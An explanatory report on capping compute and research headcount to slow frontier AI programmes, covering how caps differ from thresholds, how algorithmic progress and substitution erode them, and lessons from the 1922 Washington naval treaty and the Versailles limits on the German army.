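# Caps on compute and headcount as a way to hold frontier AI programmes at their present size

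## How a cap works and what it leaves uncapped

A frontier AI programme is a private or public organisation that builds the most capable AI models. It needs computing hardware, electricity, data and specialist staff. The leading programmes have been growing quickly. Training compute, the computing work used to make a model, has grown about fivefold a year for the largest models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year.

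A government that wants to slow this expansion can cap something the programmes consume, such as chips or researchers, and let them continue under the cap. The general term for this aim is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capability while people keep using existing models. States have long set caps of this kind on warship tonnage, soldiers, missile launchers, centrifuges, research staff, fishing fleets and aluminium production, and most of the evidence about how such caps work comes from these cases.

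"Compute" can mean either hardware or the work it does. The work is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations done, and the hardware in FLOP/s, the number it can do per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, so the rate corresponds to the car's speed.

### Caps and thresholds

A cap, or ceiling, is a limit that nobody may exceed, whereas a threshold can legally be crossed but extra duties apply above it. The two are easy to confuse in AI policy because both are usually stated in FLOP.

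The best-known compute figure is the threshold in *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. It doesn't forbid training, so a company that meets these duties may train a model with ten times as many operations, and another the year after. The European Commission explained in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that the threshold is meant to catch the most advanced models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* recommends using compute thresholds as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

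*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a cap under which states would prohibit training runs above a set size, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that undermines the limit. Running existing trained models (inference) would stay legal. Barnett calls the set size a threshold, but it is a cap because no training run may exceed it.

Caps and thresholds also need different adjustments over time. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. If the purpose is to single out a handful of leading models, the threshold will tend to rise as more models pass it. A cap meant to keep capability constant has to come down, because better methods let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations.

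### What a government can cap

The narrowest option is a limit on the operations in a single training run. A developer under that limit can still train as many models as it likes, buy more chips and hire more people. The limit's effect also depends on what counts as part of the run. Estimates of training compute usually cover only the final round of pre-training, the long stage in which a model learns from a broad body of data. The EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. If a cap covered only the final round of pre-training, a developer could shift work into later stages and stay within the law.

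A limit on installed hardware is broader, but it caps only the rate of computation, so the total can keep growing over time. Suppose a company's chips together sustain 10^19 FLOP/s. They would finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in a little under twelve days, and in a year on the same job they would do about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A hardware freeze therefore does not immediately stop the largest model from growing, because the company can put more of its chips on one run and let it run longer.

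A government might instead limit the share of compute that goes to capabilities R&D, which covers the research, data generation and training intended to make models more capable. This doesn't cap the total number of chips, so a company limited to 40 per cent can double its research compute by doubling its chips. Someone also has to decide which computing jobs count as capabilities R&D.

A cap can instead limit the number of researchers and leave compute uncapped. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves.

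Whichever quantity a government picks, it has to choose between capping the stock and capping the flow. The stock is what a programme has at a given moment, such as its installed chips, and the flow is what it adds or uses over a period, such as chips bought per quarter or operations done per year. A cap on purchases slows the growth of the stock, whereas a cap on the stock stops it.

An AI company under a cap can keep serving customers with the models it already has, which is the practical attraction of a cap over a shutdown. A trained model is a file, and training it is by far the most demanding step. By Barnett's figures, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it.

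For a system with hundreds of millions of users, inference can use several orders of magnitude more compute than training did, and on a fixed fleet customers and researchers compete for the same chips. That competition eases as inference gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year. Part of that fall came from better hardware, which a freeze would cut off. Tadepalli takes from the same work a figure of about 3.2-fold a year for the part due to algorithms, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. At that rate a frozen fleet could answer roughly three times as many requests each year. Or the company could answer the same number and move about two-thirds of its serving chips to research, so capabilities R&D would grow despite the limit on total hardware.

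### Four questions, and the routes around a limit

Four questions help in judging any such limit, whether on battleships or on chips. Did the capped quantity stop growing? Where did growth go instead? Did the programme keep the capability it already had? How did competition affect the limit? Counting usually answers the first question, but a programme can keep exactly to a limit and still expand in other ways.

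A capped programme can still grow by improving the units that the cap counts. According to *Our latest work*, a listing from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, shipments of Broadcom's TPUs (a type of AI chip) rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled. The average chip shipped was therefore about a fifth more powerful, and a cap on the number of chips would not have limited that part of the growth.

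Substitution means replacing a capped input with an uncapped one, such as staff with contractors. Developers may also rearrange the work so that less of it counts towards the cap. Toner and Fist, summing up workshops on frontier AI regulation, compared this to American banking, where financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000 and many people therefore split large sums into smaller payments. They expected strict rules tied to compute to encourage the same kind of accounting, and strict rules on big clusters to push training onto scattered or less advanced chips. They were discussing rules that impose duties on developers, and an outright prohibition gives developers a stronger reason to evade the rules.

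Growth can also be displaced to a place or an owner the cap does not cover. The dangers Barnett lists include smuggled chips, hardware in states that refuse tracking, and researchers who move to countries that are hard to monitor.

A programme can also prepare for the end of the cap. Barnett suggests that governments expecting a prohibition might stockpile compute beforehand. If the limit covers only chips, a company could use the capped years to construct buildings, install power supply and test methods it plans to use later at larger scale. All of this shortens the breakout time, which is how long a capped programme would need to reach a forbidden result if it dropped the cap.

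### A two-year freeze, worked through

Better algorithms are the hardest of these routes to close. Algorithmic progress means improved methods that achieve the same capability with less compute, so its effect is similar to adding chips. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats a fleet with better algorithms as comparable to a larger fleet without them. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base date.

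If a cap holds physical compute at an amount C while algorithms improve by a factor g each year, effective compute after t years is C × g^t. After two years, effective compute would be nine times its starting level if g is 3, and 36 times if g is 6.

Had training compute also kept growing fivefold a year, the two cases would have ended at 225 and 900 instead of 9 and 36, so the freeze removes a factor of 25 in both. Capability appears to rise with the logarithm of training compute, so doublings measure the growth better than multiples do. The freeze leaves about 3.2 of 7.8 doublings in the slower case and 5.2 of 9.8 in the faster one. To hold capability where it was, a limit on single training runs would have to fall after two years to a ninth of its original level in the slower case and a thirty-sixth in the faster one.

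Nobody knows g well. In a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell nearly threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher figure. It combines scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale. It then uses three families of Llama models, each family with its own training recipe, to estimate how much capability extra compute adds when nothing else changes, and from that, how much of the improvement at the frontier came from something other than compute. The central estimate is sixfold a year, but the plausible range runs from 1 to 50, depending on the family used. With training compute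 fixed, capability would still rise by around 0.3 units a year on the same scale, compared with the frontier's actual rise of 0.55. Two years of fixed compute would bring about 0.6 units, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and its GPT-5.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of these estimates by Anson Ho, gives a best guess of tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the figure higher, at 16- to 60-fold.

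| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Effective compute after two frozen years |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 9× |
| Frontier models, benchmark scale | 6× (1× to 50×) | 36× (1× to 2,500×) |
| All training, best guess | 10× (2× to 50×) | 100× (4× to 2,500×) |
| Catching up with capability already reached, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 256× to 3,600× |

The catch-up figures probably overstate how much a leading developer could gain with its resources frozen. They track the model that matches an existing capability with the least training compute, and one way to build such a model is distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation does not help the larger model's owner build a more capable model. For a limit on single training runs, though, catch-up is the relevant rate because it determines how soon other developers can build today's best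 models while staying under the limit.

All four rows are based on records of models that companies happened to release, and the training compute is often an estimate. Ho reports that Parker Whitfill criticised Ho's 2024 method for assuming that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. Without that assumption, the growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

### Whether the algorithms would keep improving

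The example also assumes that g stays the same after the hardware stops growing, but it could rise. AI systems already help with AI research, and if each generation speeds up work on the next, the result is recursive self-improvement, which does not depend on new chips. Tadepalli modelled this with physical compute and the number of human researchers held fixed, and found a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulation runs. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty, and the model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments.

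That omission is large, because a compute cap may also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older design of language model they replaced, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from applying a few inventions at ever larger scale. Tadepalli puts the gains that did not depend on scale at only 2.6-fold over 2012–2023, or about 9% a year. If only those gains continued, two years under a cap would multiply effective compute by 1.2 instead of 9. That is close to a minimum, since someone could still invent a method that improves results at the scale a capped company already has. The experiments also used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the conclusions about frontier models extrapolate across five orders of magnitude.

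Other work tends to support this. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a University of Chicago team found that the largest past algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes gains at the frontier mainly to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold in its data, while shared algorithmic improvements contributed a 7.5-fold gain. It covers only models that do not reason at length before answering, so it misses much of the recent progress.

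But Ho points out that capabilities improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Limits on chips do not stop a company from buying or cleaning data. Barnett gives more weight to the fast estimates and concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some of the research as well.

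## The Washington Naval Treaty: warship tonnage, 1922–1936

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty that capped the tonnage of their battleships and aircraft carriers. It stayed in force until the end of 1936. For most of that time the signatories kept their main fleets in service and built very few new battleships. The treaty is a useful test of a cap between rivals, since each government accepted limits only because the others did.

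### The race and the terms

The treaty dealt mainly with capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that carried a navy's heaviest guns. In 1921 the three largest navies were all adding capital ships. The American battleships *Colorado* and *West Virginia* were more than 90 per cent complete, and Japan wanted to keep its new *Mutsu*. In October 1921 the British Admiralty ordered armour for four battlecruisers of 45,000 tons each, according to *Continuity and Change in the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1919-1930*, a study of four steel firms. Britain's largest warship then, HMS *Hood*, displaced 41,200 tons.

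Japan agreed to a smaller fleet than its rivals partly because the treaty would shrink theirs. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw American reductions as strengthening Japan's position in the Pacific. The treaty also froze fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, which made it harder for the American and British fleets to operate near Japan.

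The treaty, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), named every capital ship each country could keep. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of the rest, including those still under construction. They had six months to make a surplus ship unfit for combat and eighteen months to sink it or break it up. The US Navy sank the unfinished battleship *Washington* as a target in November 1924, about three years after its launch.

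For the longer term the treaty set a ceiling on the total tonnage that each navy could reach as it replaced old ships.

| Country | Capital ships kept in 1922 | Capital-ship ceiling (tons) | Carrier ceiling (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

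Japan's ceiling was 60 per cent of the American or British one, which gave the 5:5:3 ratio. Britain began above its ceiling, with 580,450 tons, and would come down to it only through later replacements. In the first years, therefore, the list of named ships limited the fleets more than the ceilings did.

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun of more than 16-inch calibre. The treaty also imposed a building holiday. Apart from two British ships and some French and Italian replacements, no navy could start a new capital ship until 12 November 1931. After the holiday, a navy could replace a ship twenty years after its completion. The treaty thus capped both the stock of capital ships and the flow of new ones.

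The parties had to allow some extra building to agree on these terms. According to the naval history site Naval Gazing (2018), Japan kept *Mutsu*, and the United States in return completed *Colorado* and *West Virginia*. Britain had no battleships under construction, so it gained the right to build two new ones. All three countries scrapped more of their older ships in exchange.

### Cruisers, carriers and rebuilt battleships

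The treaty defined a capital ship as a warship, other than a carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or had guns larger than 8 inches. It did not limit how many smaller warships a navy could build. Navies responded by building cruisers of the full 10,000 tons with several 8-inch guns. Pen & Sword's *Warships After London* describes how navies competed in these "treaty cruisers" and in long-range submarines, and how France and Japan in particular used this gap in the treaty to make up for their inferiority in capital ships.

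The way the treaty measured ships also gave navies some room to build heavier ones. "Standard displacement" was the weight of a ship ready for sea, with its crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve boiler water. A cruiser could therefore carry more fuel without using any of its allowance. The USS *Pensacola*, from the first American class designed under the limits, had a standard displacement of 9,100 tons but displaced 11,512 fully loaded.

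The treaty set a ceiling on carrier tonnage but left room for growth. It classed all existing carriers as experimental, so a navy could replace them without waiting for them to age. Each country could also build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons and use hulls that it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States did this with two unfinished battlecruisers, which became the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Carriers of 10,000 tons or less fell outside the treaty's definition and did not count towards the ceiling.

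The treaty also let navies add up to 3,000 tons to each battleship they kept, for protection against aircraft and submarines. The weight could go into deck armour or bulges, which are outer compartments that absorb the force of a torpedo. With few exceptions, navies could not change the side armour or the main guns. Britain and the United States each had fifteen battleships after 1930, so each could add 45,000 tons in total, more than the permitted weight of a new battleship. They did not have to give up any other ship in exchange. This growth was limited, since the rebuilds made old ships harder to sink but gave them no heavier guns.

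### The London treaty of 1930

The United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva in 1927 to extend the limits to smaller ships. France and Italy stayed away, and the three countries failed to agree. In April 1930 they agreed on the London Naval Treaty, which NavWeaps reproduces as the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. It extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936 and required the three countries to dispose of nine more capital ships between them, though each could keep one of its own, partly disarmed, for training. This left Britain and the United States with fifteen capital ships each and Japan with nine.

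Going by the tonnages in the two treaties, the American battleship fleet shrank from about 526,000 tons to 456,000, and the British from 559,000 to 430,000, not counting any weight added in rebuilding. The cap worked on the quantity it was designed to limit, total tonnage, which first stopped growing and then fell.

London also set ceilings for the ships that Washington had left alone. The three largest navies could not exceed these totals at the end of 1936:

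| Type of ship | United States (tons) | British Commonwealth (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns over 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Cruisers with smaller guns | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

A treaty that covers more ships needs more definitions. The negotiators had to split cruisers by the size of their guns, separate cruisers from destroyers at 1,850 tons, and decide how much tonnage a navy could move from one category to another. They closed one gap by bringing small carriers into the carrier category, but they still exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less and slow, lightly armed ships of up to 2,000 tons that carried no torpedoes.

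A ceiling can also encourage building when it exceeds what a country already has. Eden Camp's *The London Naval Conference* notes that some of the 1930 limits were above existing fleets, and that the United States began building cruisers to reach its allowance. A government that wants to hold an AI programme at its present size would therefore have to base the limit on the programme's current compute and headcount. In 1930, a limit set this way would have left the United States with fewer cruisers than it believed it was entitled to.

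France and Italy did not accept the new ceilings on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The other three powers could not be sure of keeping within their own limits if a neighbour outside the agreement kept building, so they wrote a clause to cover that case.

### Keeping the fleet but losing the industry

The navies kept most of their fighting strength. In 1934 the Royal Navy still had 15 capital ships, 5 carriers and 50 cruisers, according to the British official history's chapter *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*. But planners expected seven battleships, 24 cruisers and 83 destroyers to be well past their normal age by 1942.

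The holiday did more damage to the firms that made the armour and guns. One industry chairman estimated that Sheffield had produced about 70 per cent of the armour for British warships before the First World War. The armour orders of October 1921 included 9,700 tons for the steelmaker John Brown, enough to run its plant for two years. The Admiralty suspended the orders in November, during the Washington conference, and later cancelled them. Another firm, Cammell Laird, then dropped a £250,000 plan to modernise its armour department. Its chairman said in 1929 that his armour shops had once seemed empty when they handled less than about 6,000 tons a year, and that they now handled perhaps a couple of hundred.

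These firms could not easily turn to other work. Much of their plant could only make armour, and workers needed years to learn the hardening processes. After the treaty the arms company Vickers moved as many skilled men as it could to civilian work and dismissed many others. Between 1927 and 1930 mergers reduced Sheffield's five arms producers to three. *Continuity and Change* cites the historian Richard Davenport-Hines, who found that procurement officers worried most about the scattering of research and production specialists and the loss of the firms' records and traditions.

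Some of this would have happened without the treaty. Governments cancelled large orders as soon as the war ended, and the whole steel trade had too much capacity. In August 1919 the British government told the armed services to plan their budgets as if there would be no major war for ten years. The Sheffield study also blames the firms' directors, who grew old in their posts and kept waiting for the pre-war business to return. The treaty's share of the damage is clearest in the cancelled battlecruisers, because the Admiralty had already ordered them and the firms had begun to expand to build them.

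The Admiralty saw the danger and paid to preserve some capacity. In 1922 it agreed with Hadfields and Thomas Firth, the last two makers of large armour-piercing shells, that they would maintain their plant and trained staff in return for all orders for these shells. It made a similar agreement with the armour makers in 1925, when Vickers and Armstrong each received £86,000, John Brown £49,078 and Cammell Laird £41,365.

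Members of Parliament questioned the expense. Charles Ammon said in Hansard (1926) that Britain had five armour plants and that one could supply every cruiser the treaty allowed until 1931. William Bridgeman, the navy minister, replied that the steps needed to preserve the plants and their technical staff had already been taken. The following week, Hansard records, he told another member that each maker received a share of the orders at prices reflecting the high cost of small batches. In Hansard (1927) he said that the Admiralty paid only for armour it had ordered. The Sheffield study calls the payments subsidies. Both descriptions may be accurate if the Admiralty supported the makers through the price it paid for armour.

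The arrangements preserved a core of capacity, but not enough for rearmament. *Planning and Profits*, a history of British naval arms manufacture, reports that by 1937 shortages of skills and plant were delaying rearmament, with severe bottlenecks in large guns and armour plate. An account published by the Business History Conference finds that the surviving Sheffield firms struggled to meet demand from 1936, despite years of subsidy. Between 1925 and 1935, several private firms that could build warships or their parts failed, merged or gave up their yards. The remaining builders later colluded on prices and made large profits from warship contracts.

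Lost capacity was only one reason rearmament was slow. According to the official history, money was the main limit on the navy for most of the 1930s, and the navy had less ground to recover than the air force. By the end of 1938 Britain had about 545,000 tons of naval vessels under construction. The industry had recovered, but expensively and with delays at a dangerous time. A cap that allows existing equipment to stay in use can still erode the ability to make more of it. This helps a government that wants a lasting limit, but is a disadvantage if it may need to resume building quickly.

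### Japan's withdrawal and the escalator clauses

The treaty would run until 31 December 1936 and then continue unless one of the five signatories had given two years' notice. Notice from any one country would end it for all of them. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936.

Japan objected mainly to the ratio. Its ambassador, Hirosi Saito, wrote in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish, or limit as far as possible, "aggressive war vessels". A press report of the time, *Japan to Act* (Papers Past), quotes him as saying that Japan would discard half its navy in exchange for a common upper limit with Britain and the United States.

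In its statement in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), the American government held that countries should have equal security, which need not mean equal armaments. The United States and Britain each had more than one ocean to defend, so with equal totals Japan could have had the stronger fleet in the western Pacific. Japanese officers could answer that the existing ratio left their country permanently weaker than either rival. Governments that set a ratio have to agree on who should be stronger as well as how much each may build, and they may accept a ratio in one decade and reject it in the next.

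Politics in Japan had also changed by 1934. Japan had occupied Manchuria in 1931 and drawn international condemnation, as EBSCO's *Japan Renounces Disarmament Treaties* recounts. The Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934) reported great rejoicing at Japan's decision to renounce the treaty, with senior naval officers sending the news by wireless to squadron commanders. The *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (1934) expressed regret but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. The Washington treaty gave Japan a legal way out, so it could escape the cap without cheating.

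The other governments had already prepared for rivals who might build outside the limits. Article 21 of the London treaty was an escalator clause. If the United States, Britain or Japan decided that new ships built by an outside country materially affected its security, it could notify the other two and exceed its ceiling for cruisers, destroyers or submarines. The other two could then make proportionate increases.

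Such a clause makes a cap easier to sign, because no signatory has to keep to its limit while an outsider catches up. It can also spread a local rivalry. If French building worried Britain, Britain could add cruisers, and the United States and Japan could then do the same, even if France threatened neither of them. The country that wanted the increase also judged for itself whether it was necessary.

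Britain, the United States and France signed a further treaty in March 1936 without Japan. It dropped the ceilings on total tonnage but kept limits on individual ships. According to the copy in the National Library of New Zealand, the treaty limited capital ships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 14 inches. The gun limit depended on the other Washington powers agreeing to it. Japan did not agree, so the limit returned to 16 inches in 1937. In 1938 the three signatories used another escalator clause to raise the maximum size of a battleship to 45,000 tons, the size of the battlecruisers that Britain had given up under the Washington treaty.

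### Did the treaty save money?

*Continuity and Change* credits the treaty with a drastic fall in Admiralty spending on private industry for the rest of the 1920s. Others give more weight to British finances. The ten-year planning rule predated the treaty, and *British Naval Policy* describes a period of limited money and bare essentials whose effects lasted into the Second World War. On that view, Britain might have cancelled some of its battlecruisers even without the treaty. But the Admiralty had ordered their armour under the same ten-year rule, three and a half months before the treaty, so the treaty probably accounts for at least part of the saving.

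It is less clear how much of the saving lasted. When Britain began to plan its naval renewal in the mid-1930s, the estimated cost was between £250 million and £300 million over five years, which the official history puts at no less than four times the yearly spending on naval construction in any of the previous five years. Much of that money was for replacing old ships, so the holiday had postponed part of the expense to the next decade. Britain had to pay it while Germany was rearming and the government was still trying to recover from the depression.

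*Warships After London* supports the argument that the treaty redirected the race into smaller ships, and the British figures show how far that could go. Britain gave up four battlecruisers totalling 180,000 tons and built two battleships of up to 35,000 tons each, a reduction of at least 110,000 tons. By 1930 it was allowed 146,800 tons of heavy cruisers alone. That allowance does not simply cancel out the reduction, because Britain had long trade routes to protect and would have built some of those cruisers without the treaty. A 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns was also no match for a battleship. The race in capital ships stopped for about fifteen years, while competition continued in smaller ships until the London treaty capped most of those as well.

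## The Treaty of Versailles: an army of 100,000 men

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, of whom at most 4,000 could be officers. The victors of the First World War imposed this limit on Germany in 1919, whereas the five governments in the Washington treaty agreed to its caps on ships. Germany reduced its army to 100,000 men around the start of 1921, nine months late, and kept it close to that size until 1933. By the end of 1934 the army had more than doubled.

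### Twelve years' service

The U.S. State Department's *Effectives and cadres of the German Army* prints the main articles. The army could have up to seven infantry and three cavalry divisions, and could only keep order and guard the frontiers. Germany had to dissolve the Great General Staff, which had planned its wars, and could not rebuild it in any form. Other articles banned tanks, poison gas, submarines and military aircraft.

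The drafters foresaw some of the ways Germany might replace soldiers with people the cap did not count. They cut the army's civilian administrators to a tenth of the 1913 level. This kept Germany from shifting soldiers' work to civilian staff, much as American commanders later shifted it to contractors to get round troop limits. The drafters also held customs officers and forest guards to their 1913 numbers and let the police grow only in line with the population. The treaty barred these officials from assembling for military training.

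*Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968) uses the conference records to trace a sharp dispute over length of service. A committee under the French marshal Ferdinand Foch first proposed an army of 200,000 conscripts who would each serve for a year. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, objected that Germany would then train two million men in ten years. Foch answered that an army's quality depended on its cadres, the permanent officers and sergeants who train and lead everyone else. He said that even a small standing army would give Germany "ready-made cadres for the training of a vast force".

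Lloyd George got his way. The treaty abolished conscription and required ordinary soldiers to serve for twelve consecutive years. Officers who stayed on from the old army had to serve until they were 45. No more than 5 per cent of the army could leave early in any year. A full army would therefore release at most about 13,300 men a year, 8,300 at the end of their service and 5,000 early, compared with 200,000 under Foch's scheme. The rule on long service kept the capped army from training a large reserve.

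Lloyd George and Foch also had political motives. Lloyd George had promised voters an end to conscription, and Foch probably wanted to protect conscription in France by keeping it in Germany. The negotiators gave little thought to how many soldiers Germany needed. They first lowered the total to 140,000, arguing that many soldiers in a short-service army are always still in training and so count for less. France then insisted on 100,000, over American objections, because a larger German army would have required a larger French one.

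### What the army did with its places

Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the army from 1920 to 1926, built the kind of force Foch had warned about. He had so few places to fill that he could choose recruits strictly, and twelve years of service was long enough to train each man for a post above his own. Some writers put the number of non-commissioned officers (sergeants and corporals) at 40,000, many of them training as officers. Burns and Urquidi repeat the figure with some caution. The German army of 1914 had about 120,000 non-commissioned officers for two million men. At that ratio, 40,000 would have been enough for an army of almost 700,000.

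Article 160 had capped the number of officers but not of non-commissioned officers, such as sergeants. In March 1926 the Conference of Ambassadors, the Allied body in Paris that oversaw the treaty, tried to correct this by ruling that non-commissioned officers could make up no more than a quarter of the enlisted men, or about 24,000.

An office called the Truppenamt continued the work of the old General Staff, with sections for operations, organisation, intelligence and training. The Allies complained in 1925 that it was the General Staff under another name. The historian Harold Gordon later argued that the office was legal and necessary, and the treaty left some room for that view because it named only the "Great" General Staff. But Article 160 also banned "similar organisations" and any other body formed for "preparation for war". The Truppenamt came to plan mobilisation, which seems incompatible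 with that ban.

The army also used men who did not count toward the cap. Between 20,000 and 80,000 of them belonged to the "black Reichswehr", illegal units that posed as labour troops. According to German History in Documents and Images' *The Versailles Treaty*, the army armed, funded and trained these units. The government disbanded them in 1923 after one of their leaders attempted a coup. Border guards in the east eventually numbered about 45,000, many of them recruited from the Stahlhelm, a veterans' league.

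In 1920 the Allies agreed that the German police could grow to 150,000 men. Many of these policemen lived in barracks under former army officers and took part in army manoeuvres. In 1935 the army formed three infantry divisions from armed police.

The military value of the unofficial forces is hard to judge. General Milne, the head of the British army, reported in 1930 that the patriotic leagues could supply about two million partially trained men. The British military attaché in Berlin, Colonel Marshall-Cornwall, thought two years later that rivalry between the leagues made them less dangerous. When the German army expanded, it found the training of its reserves unsatisfactory.

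Discharging soldiers early was another way to train more men. In 1925 Allied inspectors estimated that a quarter of the army was leaving early, five times the legal limit, and that Germany had at least 180,000 effective soldiers. The ambassadors declared the matter settled that November. The abuse seems to have shrunk later, since the British attaché estimated that about 7,000 men were trained beyond the legal limit in 1929.

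Germany went abroad for the banned weapons. In March 1922 the army signed a preliminary contract with the aircraft maker Junkers to build planes in the Soviet Union. It also negotiated with the Soviet government over an air base, flight training and poison gas, and later over tanks. German pilots and tank crews could then train where Allied inspectors had no right to go. The arrangement became public only in 1926. It preserved skills but produced little equipment. In 1931 the army had ten working tanks and 70 aircraft.

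### The Inter-Allied control commission

The Allies sent three commissions to Germany to check the terms for the army, navy and air force. The treaty let them visit any place in the country as often as they wished, according to the text in the U.S. State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*. The military commission had 337 officers and about 700 other ranks. Inspectors went through nearly 7,000 factories, and by 1923 the Allies had destroyed more weapons than Germany had owned at the start of the war.

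The commission had no power to force Germany to cooperate with its inspections. When German liaison officers delayed a visit or withheld documents, it had to ask the Allied governments to apply pressure, and those governments disagreed about how much to apply. In January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, over unpaid reparations. Germany then refused to admit French or Belgian inspectors, and inspections almost entirely stopped for nearly two years.

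The inspections resumed in September 1924 with almost 800 visits in six weeks. The inspectors found that Germany had revived the General Staff, was training short-term recruits and still had police organised on military lines. In June 1925 the Allies listed thirteen violations, which they said would together allow Germany to rebuild a mass army. Relations improved later that year with the Locarno treaties, and Britain was impatient to end the inspections. The Allies accepted German promises on most of the outstanding points and withdrew the commission on 31 January 1927.

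Time's *Momentous Transition* reported that Foch had announced full German compliance, and added that he of all men knew this was untrue. The magazine still thought Germany had disarmed enough to make France safe. Anthony Eden told Parliament that the commission's final report went to the League of Nations in July 1927 and stayed in its archives (Hansard, 1933). A Belgian senator had parts of it published in November 1927. *Germany's Obligations*, a press summary on Papers Past, lists hidden arms, militarised police and army regulations based on the forces of a great power. The regulations suggest that the officers were already preparing to run a much bigger army.

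Burns and Urquidi conclude from later research in captured German documents that the inspectors missed no important violation, though they allow that people who break treaties may not write everything down. Violations did not increase after the inspectors left, even though the League never carried out an inspection of its own. In February 1927 the army's chiefs told the cabinet that they had about 350,000 illegal rifles and 12,000 machine guns, with enough ammunition for one day of battle.

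### From 100,000 to 550,000

The growth began modestly, with a plan from late 1932, before Hitler took power, to add about 20 men to each infantry company. Late in 1933 Hitler decided to treble the army to 300,000 men in 21 divisions. On 16 March 1935 he announced the return of conscription and a new target of 36 divisions, or 550,000 men. Two historians, B. Mueller-Hillebrand and Georges Castellan, give different figures for the army's size in the years before this announcement:

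| Date | Mueller-Hillebrand | Castellan |
|---|---|---|
| 1931–1932 | 100,000 | 96,000 |
| April 1933 | 102,000 | 130,000 |
| Autumn 1933 | 110,000 | 160,000 |
| April 1934 | 170,000 | 215,000 |
| Autumn 1934 | 240,000 | 290,000 |

On either count, the army grew by a factor of two and a half to three in about two years. Germany sent nearly 1.5 million men into Poland in September 1939, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum.

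### Did the cap restrain the army or prepare it?

The cap held down the size of the German army for about twelve years. In 1929 Britain had more than 400,000 soldiers, France more than 350,000 in Europe alone and Poland more than 250,000. In 1930 Milne wrote that the German army was no threat to the peace of Europe. The rule on long service also had the effect Lloyd George wanted. Miskimon, writing for the Warfare History Network, notes that the treaty left Germany without a large pool of trained men until conscription created one.

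The opposing view is that the cap gave Germany an ideal core for a larger army. *Transformation of the German Reichsheer*, a thesis on the army's methods, argues that the army's work on doctrine, organisation and training laid the foundation for its later expansion and its early victories in the Second World War. Burns and Urquidi provide some support for this, finding that the army gained far more strength from what the treaty allowed, such as careful selection and strong discipline, than from violating it.

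Both views can be true, because the twelve-year rule kept Germany from putting millions of men through brief training and also gave the army years to train a small number very well. The drafters could have prevented the second effect by choosing short service, but Germany would then have had a much larger reserve. An AI company with a fixed number of research posts would have a similar reason to fill them with its best people and prepare them to lead bigger teams.

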